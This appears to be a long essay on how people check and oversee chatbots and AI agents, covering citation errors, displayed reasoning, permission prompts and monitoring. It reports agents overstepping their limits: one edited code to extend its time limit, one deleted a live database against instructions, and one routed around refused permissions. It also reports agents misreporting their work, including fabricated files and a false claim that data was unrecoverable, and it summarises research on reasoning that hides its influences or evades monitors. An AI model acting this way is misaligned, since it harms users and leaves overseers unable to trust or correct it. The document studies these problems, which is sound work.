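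These gaps matter more for finding out who caused an error than for checking a fact. Avianca's lawyers could establish that *Varghese* did not exist without ChatGPT's system instructions, because anyone can look up a court decision. To find out who caused a chatbot's one-sided financial advice, a customer would need to know whether the operator had told it to favour the operator's own products. She cannot establish that from the transcript or the chatbot's displayed reasoning, which may not reflect how the answer came about.

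### Whether people check

Few people seem to open the links that many chatbots and search engines now attach to their answers, though these links should make checking easier. *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1 percent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. These were searches rather than conversations, and many were probably for trivial facts that nobody needs to verify, so the rate for important questions could be higher.

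Links can also reassure people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Mitchell and colleagues describe trusting an answer because it has citations as an incorrect shortcut, along with taking fluent writing for accurate writing. Readers can make both mistakes with a fluent legal brief that contains many precise citations.

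Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. An explanation made participants more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong, but they relied less on wrong answers that came with sources. Sources can help, but an interface that relies on them needs users who will read them.

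Confidence in the tool seems to matter as well. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI-assisted work from 319 people in office and professional jobs. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. These are self-reports, and they don't establish cause and effect. Someone may stop checking because she trusts the tool, or trust it because she has often checked it and found it reliable.

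Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and let them consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly arranged for the assistant to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People could have spotted the wrong answers with a little thought. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate the effect.

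None of these studies measures how often people check a chatbot's answer before using it for something important at work. Participants had little to lose by getting a laboratory puzzle wrong, while the lawyers in the court cases had their reputations at stake. But the list of court cases includes only people who were caught, so it can't be used to calculate that rate either.

### When checking pays

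Not checking can be reasonable. Let p be the probability that an answer contains a serious error, q the probability that a check would catch it, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With a check, the user pays c and still suffers the errors she misses, so her expected cost is c + p(1 − q)L. The check pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

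**p × q × L > c**

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of answers contain an error that would cost $200, and that checking an answer takes $6 worth of time. A check that catches 80 percent of errors saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 per answer, which is more than the $6 it costs. The other rows show the results for a weaker check or a better model.

| Error rate | Chance of catching the error | Value of the check | Cost of the check | Does it pay? |
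|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | $8.00 | $6 | Yes |
| 5% | 40% | $4.00 | $6 | No |
| 2% | 80% | $3.20 | $6 | No |

A user who knows little about the subject may be in the second row. She is better off not checking, because she would miss most errors anyway. Telling her to be more careful won't help much unless she also has a better way to check. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real. Asking took almost no effort, but the answer was useless because a system that had invented the case was likely to confirm it.

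The last row shows that a better model can lead to more errors in finished work. With the 5 percent model, the user checks and misses a fifth of the errors, so 1 percent of her finished answers are wrong. With the better model she sensibly stops checking, and 2 percent are wrong. Her expected cost, counting both time and losses, falls from $8 to $4, but the people who receive her work get twice as many errors.

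The rule also gives the wrong answer when someone else bears part of the loss. If $150 of the $200 would fall on her client, the 80 percent check is worth only $2 to the user, and she may skip it even though it is worth $8 to them together. Sanctions shift some of that loss back to the person who could have prevented it. By Vaquill's count, when American orders against lawyers included a payment, the median was $3,000, far more than it costs to look up a few citations.

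The simplest checks don't catch every error. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings by LawDistrict, a legal-documents company. Invented cases were 53 percent of the errors, misdescribed real cases 26 percent and false quotations 20 percent. A free online lookup will catch an invented case, but as Hicks explains, someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. The lawyer also needs a citator, a tool that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions, to find out whether a later court has overturned the case.

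Some errors take even more knowledge to detect. Hicks cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every citation in such a brief is real and every quotation is accurate, so only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice the problem. That makes the check expensive. As models invent fewer cases, errors of this kind will probably make up a larger share of those that remain.

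Users still need to check the output of specialised tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent even though they retrieve documents before answering. Newer versions may do better. But at a 17 percent error rate, even the 40 percent check in the example would be worth $13.60 and pay for itself.

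### Making people think before they accept advice

An interface can try to change the user's behaviour instead of leaving her to judge what is worth the effort. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this before ChatGPT existed. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would contain fewer carbohydrates but taste similar. Some immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and an explanation. Others first had to ask, wait, or make their own choice.

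Participants who faced one of these obstacles accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who received only an explanation, though they still accepted some. The obstacles helped people who enjoy difficult thinking more than people who don't. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that adds such obstacles to its chatbot could lose annoyed customers to a competitor.

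Later work suggests that making checks easier is another way to get people to do them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made it easier to check, and a larger reward for the right answer also changed how much they relied on the AI. This is roughly what the checking rule predicts, since the explanation lowers c and the reward raises L. A maze is a favourable case, however, because anyone can trace a marked path to see whether it reaches the exit, while few answers about tax or medicine are so easy to check.

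Mitchell and colleagues still want developers to add friction at strategic points. They also cite evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them, which suggests that customer satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an interface supports checking. A user may need to stop and think when copying a drug dose into a patient's notes, but not when drafting a birthday message. A chatbot often can't distinguish these cases, so its designers have to choose between annoying the user who is writing the message and failing to stop the one copying the dose.

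### How far chat passes the three tests

Chatbot users usually have a good record of the conversation but a poor record of what produced the chatbot's answers. The conversation is enough to show that Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong advice, but it would not be enough to show that an operator had told its chatbot to give such advice. Chat therefore passes the first test for users who want to know what the chatbot said, but often fails it if they want to know why it said it.

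Whether a user can check a chatbot's answer depends mostly on the subject and on what she knows. A court citation is easy to verify against a public source that the chatbot did not write. A summary of a long report takes more work, because she may have to read the report she had hoped to skip. Strategic advice may have no source to compare it with. OpenAI's terms impose the same duty to evaluate the output in all these cases, although the chance of success varies greatly. That duty is fair for a lawyer, who has the training and the databases to check a citation. It is harder to justify for a tenant who asks a chatbot about her eviction because she can't afford a lawyer.

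Chat does best on the third test because a reply has no effect until the user acts on it. Schwartz could have checked his cases before LoDuca signed. The pressure to hurry usually comes from outside the conversation, as it did for Moffatt, who had a flight to catch the next day.

Other people affected by a chatbot's answer are much less able to check it than the user. Avianca's lawyers had not seen the conversation when they answered the brief, and could expose the invented cases only because court decisions are public. If a manager asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, in breach of OpenAI's terms, a rejected applicant has no public source to consult. She probably doesn't know that the conversation took place, and the transcript is in the account of the manager she would want to complain about.

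## Tool use and displayed reasoning, from 2024

When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for case law in early 2023, the model only generated text. Chatbot makers have since connected their models to search engines, to programs that run code, and to users' files and accounts. A reply that looks just like the ones Schwartz received may now follow dozens of operations that the reader never sees. Some systems also split a task among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model that each do one part and report back.

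Magentic-One, an experimental system of five agents, shows how much work can go into a short answer. Epperson and colleagues (2025) gave it a quiz question that asked for the two cities, among US presidents' birthplaces, that lie farthest apart from west to east. One agent planned and coordinated the work, while the others wrote code, ran it, read files and browsed the web. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report that the agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour.

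Those two names involve a judgement. The easternmost birthplace is John Adams's, which was in Braintree, Massachusetts, in 1735 and is in Quincy today. Either name is defensible, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that there was a choice. She could find this out much faster from a list of birthplaces than from the log, so by the checking rule the log is probably not worth reading. It would be more useful if the agents had also sent emails or altered files, because a list of birthplaces wouldn't show that.

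### One request through the loop

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies under a small light that switched on and off. Tracking software had already estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to report how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off.

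An agent does a task like this by making tool calls in a loop. The model starts with the request and a description of the available tools. After each tool call, the software adds the result to the text so far and feeds the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model generates a final reply or the software reaches a limit on time or steps. The table shows a simplified run of the fly task and the kind of display a user might see.

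| Step | What happens | What the interface might show |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user asks for the flies' average speeds | Her own message |
| Tool call | The model generates a request to open the data file | A line such as "Reading file" |
| Result | The software returns rows of speeds, perhaps only the first few hundred | Nothing, unless she expands the line |
| Next tool call | The model generates a program to calculate the averages | "Running code", with the program behind a click |
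| Result | The software returns some numbers or an error message | A tick or a warning sign |
| Further rounds | After an error, the model generates a corrected program | More lines of the same kind |
| Final reply | The model generates a summary of the work | The summary and a link to the results |

Most of the scientific decisions in this run are in the program, which selects the flies and frames included in the average. The user sees one short line about the program while it runs. She can open it if the product allows, but nothing indicates that this click matters more than the others.

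Sub-agents hide more of the work. The main model can call a sub-agent like any other tool, sending it an instruction and receiving a short report. The final reply may then be a summary of summaries, generated by a model that never received the details.

An agent has to turn the user's goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. Passi and Singh call this the goal-plan-execution gap. A chatbot that recommends a way to average the speeds handles only the first stage, and the user has to write or at least run the program herself.

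### What a short summary leaves out

The first loss comes from compression, because a reply of a few sentences has to omit most of a long run and may omit the step that decided the result.

In the fly laboratory, the agent produced a tidy file with averages within the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh give the pseudonym Ryo, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged those figures across the flies.

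An invented example with three flies shows how the shortcut can produce the right numbers. The speeds are in millimetres per second.

| | Light on | Light off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly A | 20 | 9 | +11 |
| Fly B | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| Fly C | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Average of all three | 14 | 9 | +5 |

An agent that looks only at fly B gets the same answer as one that does the work properly. But fly A reacted more than twice as strongly as fly B, and fly C slowed down slightly. If the agent runs the same program on the next batch and picks a fly like C, it will report that the light makes flies slower. Someone who reads only the summary of the first run would have no reason to expect this.

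An agent can also reach a result by breaking a rule. In 2024, Sakana AI, a software company, introduced The AI Scientist, a system to automate scientific research. During testing, some of its experiments ran past the team's time limit. Instead of making the experiments faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A message that such an experiment had finished could be accurate but omit this attempt, which the team needed to know about.

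Few people could use a display that showed everything, although it would avoid compression. According to Passi and Singh, the relevant records are spread across plans, tool calls, memory and other parts of the system, and even someone who has all of them often can't establish why the agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

### Five things a user needs to know

A more selective display has to start from what users need to find out. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems in communication between people and agents. Five of them concern information the agent should give the user.

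| The user's question | An example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | ChatGPT could browse the web, but its code tool could not. Asked to chart a public data set, it charted simulated data instead. |
| What is it about to do? | An agent frees up space on a server by deleting old files, including project documents that the owner had meant to review. |
| What is it doing now? | An agent that is planning a holiday emails the user's boss to ask for a raise, because a bigger budget would allow a better trip. |
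| Did it change anything else? | An agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card, because the card makes the flight cheaper. |
| Did it achieve the goal? | An agent delivers a 100-page literature survey, and the reader can't tell whether it looked in all the relevant places. |

Only the ChatGPT chart comes from a test. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, based the list on their experience building agents and on earlier research, so it doesn't measure how often each problem occurs. It does show that the problems arise at different times. An excellent report on the deleted files the next morning gives the user a record she can check, but it fails the third test.

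Bansal and colleagues recognise that answering all five questions in full would overwhelm people. In one of their examples, an agent manages a user's social media accounts and notifies her of every draft and schedule change. Among dozens of notifications, the agent tells her that a post will now coincide with a sensitive event in her industry. She misses it, and the post causes a backlash. The agent disclosed the conflict in time, but sending so many other notifications had much the same effect as not disclosing it.

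Users also can't always rely on past experience with an agent, because it may do the same task differently each time. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that proves a theorem twice but checks the proof with a separate program in only one of the runs. A user who carefully inspected that run would be wrong to assume that the other included the same check.

They suggest remedies such as an overview that lets the user drill down into the details, links to original sources, and a summary of significant changes after the run. All of these could reduce compression, but a summary of changes is reliable only if whoever or whatever writes it includes the changes that matter.

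### When the agent writes its own report

The second loss is substitution, in which the system that acted also writes the account of what it did. The model generates the summary at the end of a run and may draw on the results of the tool calls, but nothing in the basic loop forces the summary to match them. Because the scientists wanted an average of all the flies, a report on the fly task could state that the agent had computed one even if it had not. The Delta passenger's chat assistant may have made the same kind of error when it told her that her return flight was still booked.

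Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence that agents' reports can mislead. A model may name a tool that does not exist, call a real one with the wrong inputs, or misreport what it returned. In studies, some agents that could not complete a task hid the failure by fabricating a file or replacing an unavailable source with another. Readers may find such a report more convincing than an honest account of the failure.

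A false report can also affect what the user does next. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, despite his instructions to change nothing. The agent told him that he could not restore the data by going back to an earlier version. He tried anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

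Mitchell and colleagues suggest that auditors compare summaries with the raw logs of an agent's actions. This works best if the software around the model writes the log, because that software can record each tool call regardless of how the model later describes it. But raw logs are long, so a user who reads one to avoid substitution may have to read thousands of words. If she asks a model to summarise the log, she again relies on a model's account.

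Some records avoid both problems because ordinary software can produce them and they are short. A file system can list the files that changed during a run, an email account has a folder of sent messages, and a bank statement lists payments. None of these depends on the agent's description of its work. Lemkin would have learned from such records that his data was gone, but not that he could get it back. They also cover only the changes that software records. The fly averages would have passed a check of the changed files, because the agent saved the file it was supposed to save.

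### Displayed reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced to the public in September 2024, generate a long passage of working before they answer. Researchers call this passage a chain of thought. When displayed, it might seem a better guide than a summary to how the model reached its answer, but researchers call it faithful only if it reflects what actually led to the answer.

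Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others put the answer in a file's metadata or presented it as information obtained without permission. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the displayed reasoning mentioned the hint.

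The displayed reasoning usually did not mention the hint that had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of what had changed it. Unfaithful passages also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long explanation is not evidence of candour.

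These percentages depend heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which DeepSeek R1 mentioned hints in 66.6 percent of cases, compared with the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues found. Differences in the hints and in how the researchers judged the answers may explain much of the gap. Model averages in the later experiment ranged from 39.8 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

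How often a model acknowledged a hint depended as much on the type of hint as on the model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4 percent of hints about how a grader would score the answer, but only 24.2 percent of hints that appealed to its tendency to agree with the user. A single faithfulness score for that model would therefore be of little use to someone who wants to know whether it is flattering her.

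Still, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models, even after allowing for false positives. Displayed reasoning has become more informative, but a user can't conclude that something played no part in an answer just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, think that hint tests make displayed reasoning look less useful than it is. A model that receives the answer in a hint has nothing to work out, so it can use the hint without writing about it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, they made the misbehaviour in earlier experiments harder, so that models needed to write several steps to carry it out, and a monitor could detect those steps. Models could learn to hide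 their intentions, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

That is a good reply to anyone who would ignore displayed reasoning altogether, and it suggests how a user should read it. If an agent works out a tax bill in twelve steps, it probably needed most of them, so an error in one is worth investigating. If it recommends one of two similar hotels, it didn't need written reasoning to choose. Its remarks about the location may be accurate but unrelated to its choice, which could have been due to an instruction from the operator. Emmons and colleagues were mainly concerned with catching serious harm during a run, and for that purpose a model's unreliable explanations of small preferences matter less.

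Passi and Singh argue that asking an agent to explain itself is a "poor, if not harmful, substitute" for a reliable audit. This criticism is fair for explanations that the model generates after the work, but too sweeping for reasoning that it needed to do the work. How useful either is also depends on the model. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

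### What the vendor chooses to show

Users can't inspect even an imperfect chain of thought unless the vendor displays it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, it showed customers a model-generated summary and withheld the original text. Its stated reasons included the user experience, its competitive position and monitoring the original for signs of misbehaviour. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which displayed its reasoning in full. A few weeks later, OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries for o3-mini.

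Anthropic, by contrast, began to show less of its models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet displayed its full reasoning when it came out in February 2025. With Claude 4, three months later, a smaller model began to condense the longest passages, which Anthropic said were about 5 percent of the total. Customers who needed the original text could contact the sales department. The reasoning text was already uncertain evidence, and the summaries also shorten it and replace its wording, although few customers would have read the longest passages anyway.

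Keeping a model's original reasoning text from customers may preserve the text's value as a warning of misbehaviour. A company that displays the text has a reason to train the model to produce reasoning that looks respectable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning could teach it to misbehave without expressing them.

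But then only the company sees the warning. The original reasoning helps the company inspect the agent, but it doesn't help the person who has to answer for the agent's work. A customer who suspects that an agent favoured the company's own products would have to ask the company to examine the evidence, even though the company has an interest in the outcome.

A vendor can change these displays in an update without changing the agent. A firm that builds its review process around a detailed view of an agent's steps has no assurance that the view will still exist next year, unless its contract requires the vendor to keep it.

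### The vendor's convenience and the overseer's needs

Even a vendor that shows a great deal may show the wrong things. Samir Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, argued in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (2025) that people can't currently oversee agents effectively, partly because of the gap between goals, plans and execution, and partly because it is hard to observe what an agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues, including Passi, draw on that paper when they complain that agents present their processing on the system's terms rather than those of the person overseeing it.

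His later work with Singh explains why this happens. Designers often start from what the system can easily display. A scrolling log of tool calls is easy to build because the software already has the information, but it does little to help a user notice that the agent has kept a false item from a search result and is now relying on it. Passi and Singh call this approach technology-centred transparency. They add that companies find it easier to provide a confirmation prompt than a usable account of what the agent has done. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" because they could approve important actions and interrupt the agent at any time. Passi and Singh point out that users who can't tell what the agent has done won't know when to intervene.

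Ryo's method of checking shows what a display designed for the overseer might look like. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. Ryo looked at a plot with one line for each front leg. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't follow this pattern, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis, and he can see this in seconds without reading any code.

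The plot works because Ryo knows how flies walk, but he chose it with a particular kind of error in mind, and it would miss others. For example, the programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one frame of video. The lines would still alternate, but if the leg changed between ground and air every ten frames, a tenth of the labels would be wrong.

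This is a difficulty for both Passi's position and the vendors'. If a display shows only what the overseer needs, someone must decide in advance what that will be. Shneiderman's chart of young offenders was useful because nobody had made that choice. Passi and Singh accept that experts doing high-stakes work may need the detailed traces, while novices may be better off with alerts and simple summaries. Their evidence comes largely from one laboratory whose staff examine agents' work for a living, and most users have neither the time nor the training to do the same.

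Their most practical suggestion is to let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. In the first fly task, clicking on the average speed would lead to the program, and a biologist who can read code might notice that it used only one fly. Someone who gave the job to an agent because she can't program would still miss it. She would need to see, beside the average, how many flies it was based on, and the software would have to count the flies itself instead of copying the number from the model's summary.

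## Asking permission before each action, from 2025

A biologist who sees a count of the flies beside an average can question the result after the agent has finished. That is soon enough for a data file, but too late for a payment or a message to a client. So companies first addressed this problem by making agents stop and ask permission before acting.

### Confirmations, takeover and watch mode

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model could order groceries or book a table by interpreting screenshots of a web page, clicking and typing.

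OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes several ways to keep the user in charge. Operator should ask for the user's approval before a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. When a page needs a password or card number, the user takes over the browser to type it, and Operator does not record what they enter. On particularly sensitive sites, such as email and banking, a watch mode requires the user to supervise closely so that they can catch mistakes. OpenAI also trained Operator to decline some tasks, such as bank transactions.

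These controls require different kinds of effort. A confirmation takes one decision, and a takeover makes the user carry out the step herself. Watch mode requires continuous attention, which Bainbridge thought people did badly. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and warned that a user who has to watch may still be distracted or complacent, like a driver who must keep her hands on the wheel of a car that steers itself. They also point out that stopping an agent is harder than it sounds, because the software has to abandon, finish or reverse whatever it was doing.

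Another weakness of Operator's confirmations was that they depended on the model. OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, which covers a later version, says only that the company aims to have the model ask before it finalises a purchase or sends an email. OpenAI gave that version extra training on when to confirm and when to refuse, but even a well-trained model can occasionally fail to ask. Software around the model can enforce confirmations more reliably, if it can tell which actions need them.

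### Allow-lists and automatic approval

Coding agents work on a programmer's own computer and may run dozens of commands for one job. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could avoid the prompts by switching them off, listing commands the agent could run without asking, or confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as laborious to maintain.

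Many users make their allow-lists so broad that they exclude very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five percent allowed every such command. Another 43 percent had rules that allowed, for example, any Python program, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

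Auto mode gives the decision to another model, called a classifier. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because version control normally keeps earlier copies. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

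On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI also let users approve an action once, for a whole session, or for longer (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*).

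### The cost of asking

If an agent asks permission for each of the 60 actions it takes to organise a conference, and the user needs 20 seconds to check each one, she would spend 20 minutes checking. She would also have to stay near the computer, because the prompts would arrive throughout the run. If only four of the actions are consequential, such as paying a deposit or emailing the speakers, and the agent asks only about those, she would spend 80 seconds.

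Four may be an overestimate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of the tool calls in a large sample were irreversible. Some reversible actions deserve a prompt too, but most of the 60 prompts would be about searches and drafts.

The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the software misclassifies ten harmless actions as consequential, the user gets 14 prompts and spends a little under five minutes on them. If it classifies an email to all the speakers as a draft, the email goes out without her approval, and she could lose the keynote speaker. She may also be less watchful than a user who gets no prompts at all, because she expects a prompt before anything important.

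An agent can reasonably err on the side of asking, up to the point where the user stops reading the requests. But the type of action is often a poor guide to its consequences. Sending code is routine when it goes to a team's private store but may be a leak when it goes to a public website. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared server. A request to "clean up old branches" might refer only to copies on the user's own machine.

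Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary calls and missed 17 percent of the overreaching ones. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

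Fifty-two cases is a small sample, but Anthropic sensibly concludes from it that auto mode is a big improvement for someone who had switched the permission prompts off, and arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. It therefore matters how many people check that carefully.

### Whether people read the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93 percent it gave in its earlier account of auto mode. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. But careful users would also approve 97 percent of prompts if 97 percent of the actions were fine, so the figure alone can't prove fatigue.

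A better test is to show people something they should refuse. In an experiment for Anthropic, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers caught only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

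The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It reports that, among sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

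The experiment also gives some idea of how much it might help to show fewer prompts. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The table applies those rates to the two ways of asking.

| When the software asks | Dangerous commands that lead to a prompt | Prompts for these that the user refuses | Dangerous commands stopped |
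|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action, late in a long session | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Before consequential actions, with perfect sorting | 100% | 17% | 17% |
| Before consequential actions, with a quarter missed | 75% | 17% | 13% |

On these figures, sorting would do worse than asking every time only if it missed more than about seven in ten dangerous commands. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline, but the testers may have got tired. Even with perfect sorting, the user would approve five out of six dangerous commands, so she needs prompts that are easier to judge as well as fewer of them.

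Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third that they skimmed them, and a fifth that they approved by default. Three quarters said they checked more closely when a request was to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

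People are poor judges of their own attention, and volunteers for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most people do. The interviews are more useful for explaining why people stop reading. One participant complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said that if he had three hours to deliver, he would not read anything and would ship the code if it worked.

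Refusing a request doesn't always prevent what the user objected to, either. One participant turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to reject an approach as well as a single action. A user could then forbid anything that needs her password, not just opening the file where she keeps it. Auto mode has the same problem, since a blocked agent is supposed to look for another way.

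In an experiment by Ting Yan that Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model. For most rules, participants chose to have the agent ask them at the time, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

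### Monitoring instead of approving

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that a user can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as she is "in a position to intervene when it matters". The company analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its public API, which other businesses use to access its models.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

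That is plausible, but the numbers would look similar if experienced users were paying less attention. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing the next one. Under automatic approval she can only interrupt it, so interruptions may rise even if she catches fewer mistakes. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. Users stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent of interruptions, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7 percent. The study doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

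Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it benefits when customers trust agents with longer jobs. It used Claude to classify the data because its privacy rules prevented staff from reading the conversations. The company acknowledges both limits, and also acknowledges that much of its evidence comes from programmers. Programmers can often test an agent's work by running the code, but people who delegate their correspondence can't test it that way.

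Monitoring also gets harder as tasks become more complex. On the API, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks, but 67 percent for the most complex. The typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn. A user can hardly stay ready to intervene for that long unless something draws her attention back at the right moment.

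On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of these stops, the most common reason, and asked for approval in 11 percent. Users can often choose between approaches better than they can judge a request for approval, because they know what they want even if they can't read a shell command. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out an action. Some users may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, but the rejection rate suggests that people do read plans.

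### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

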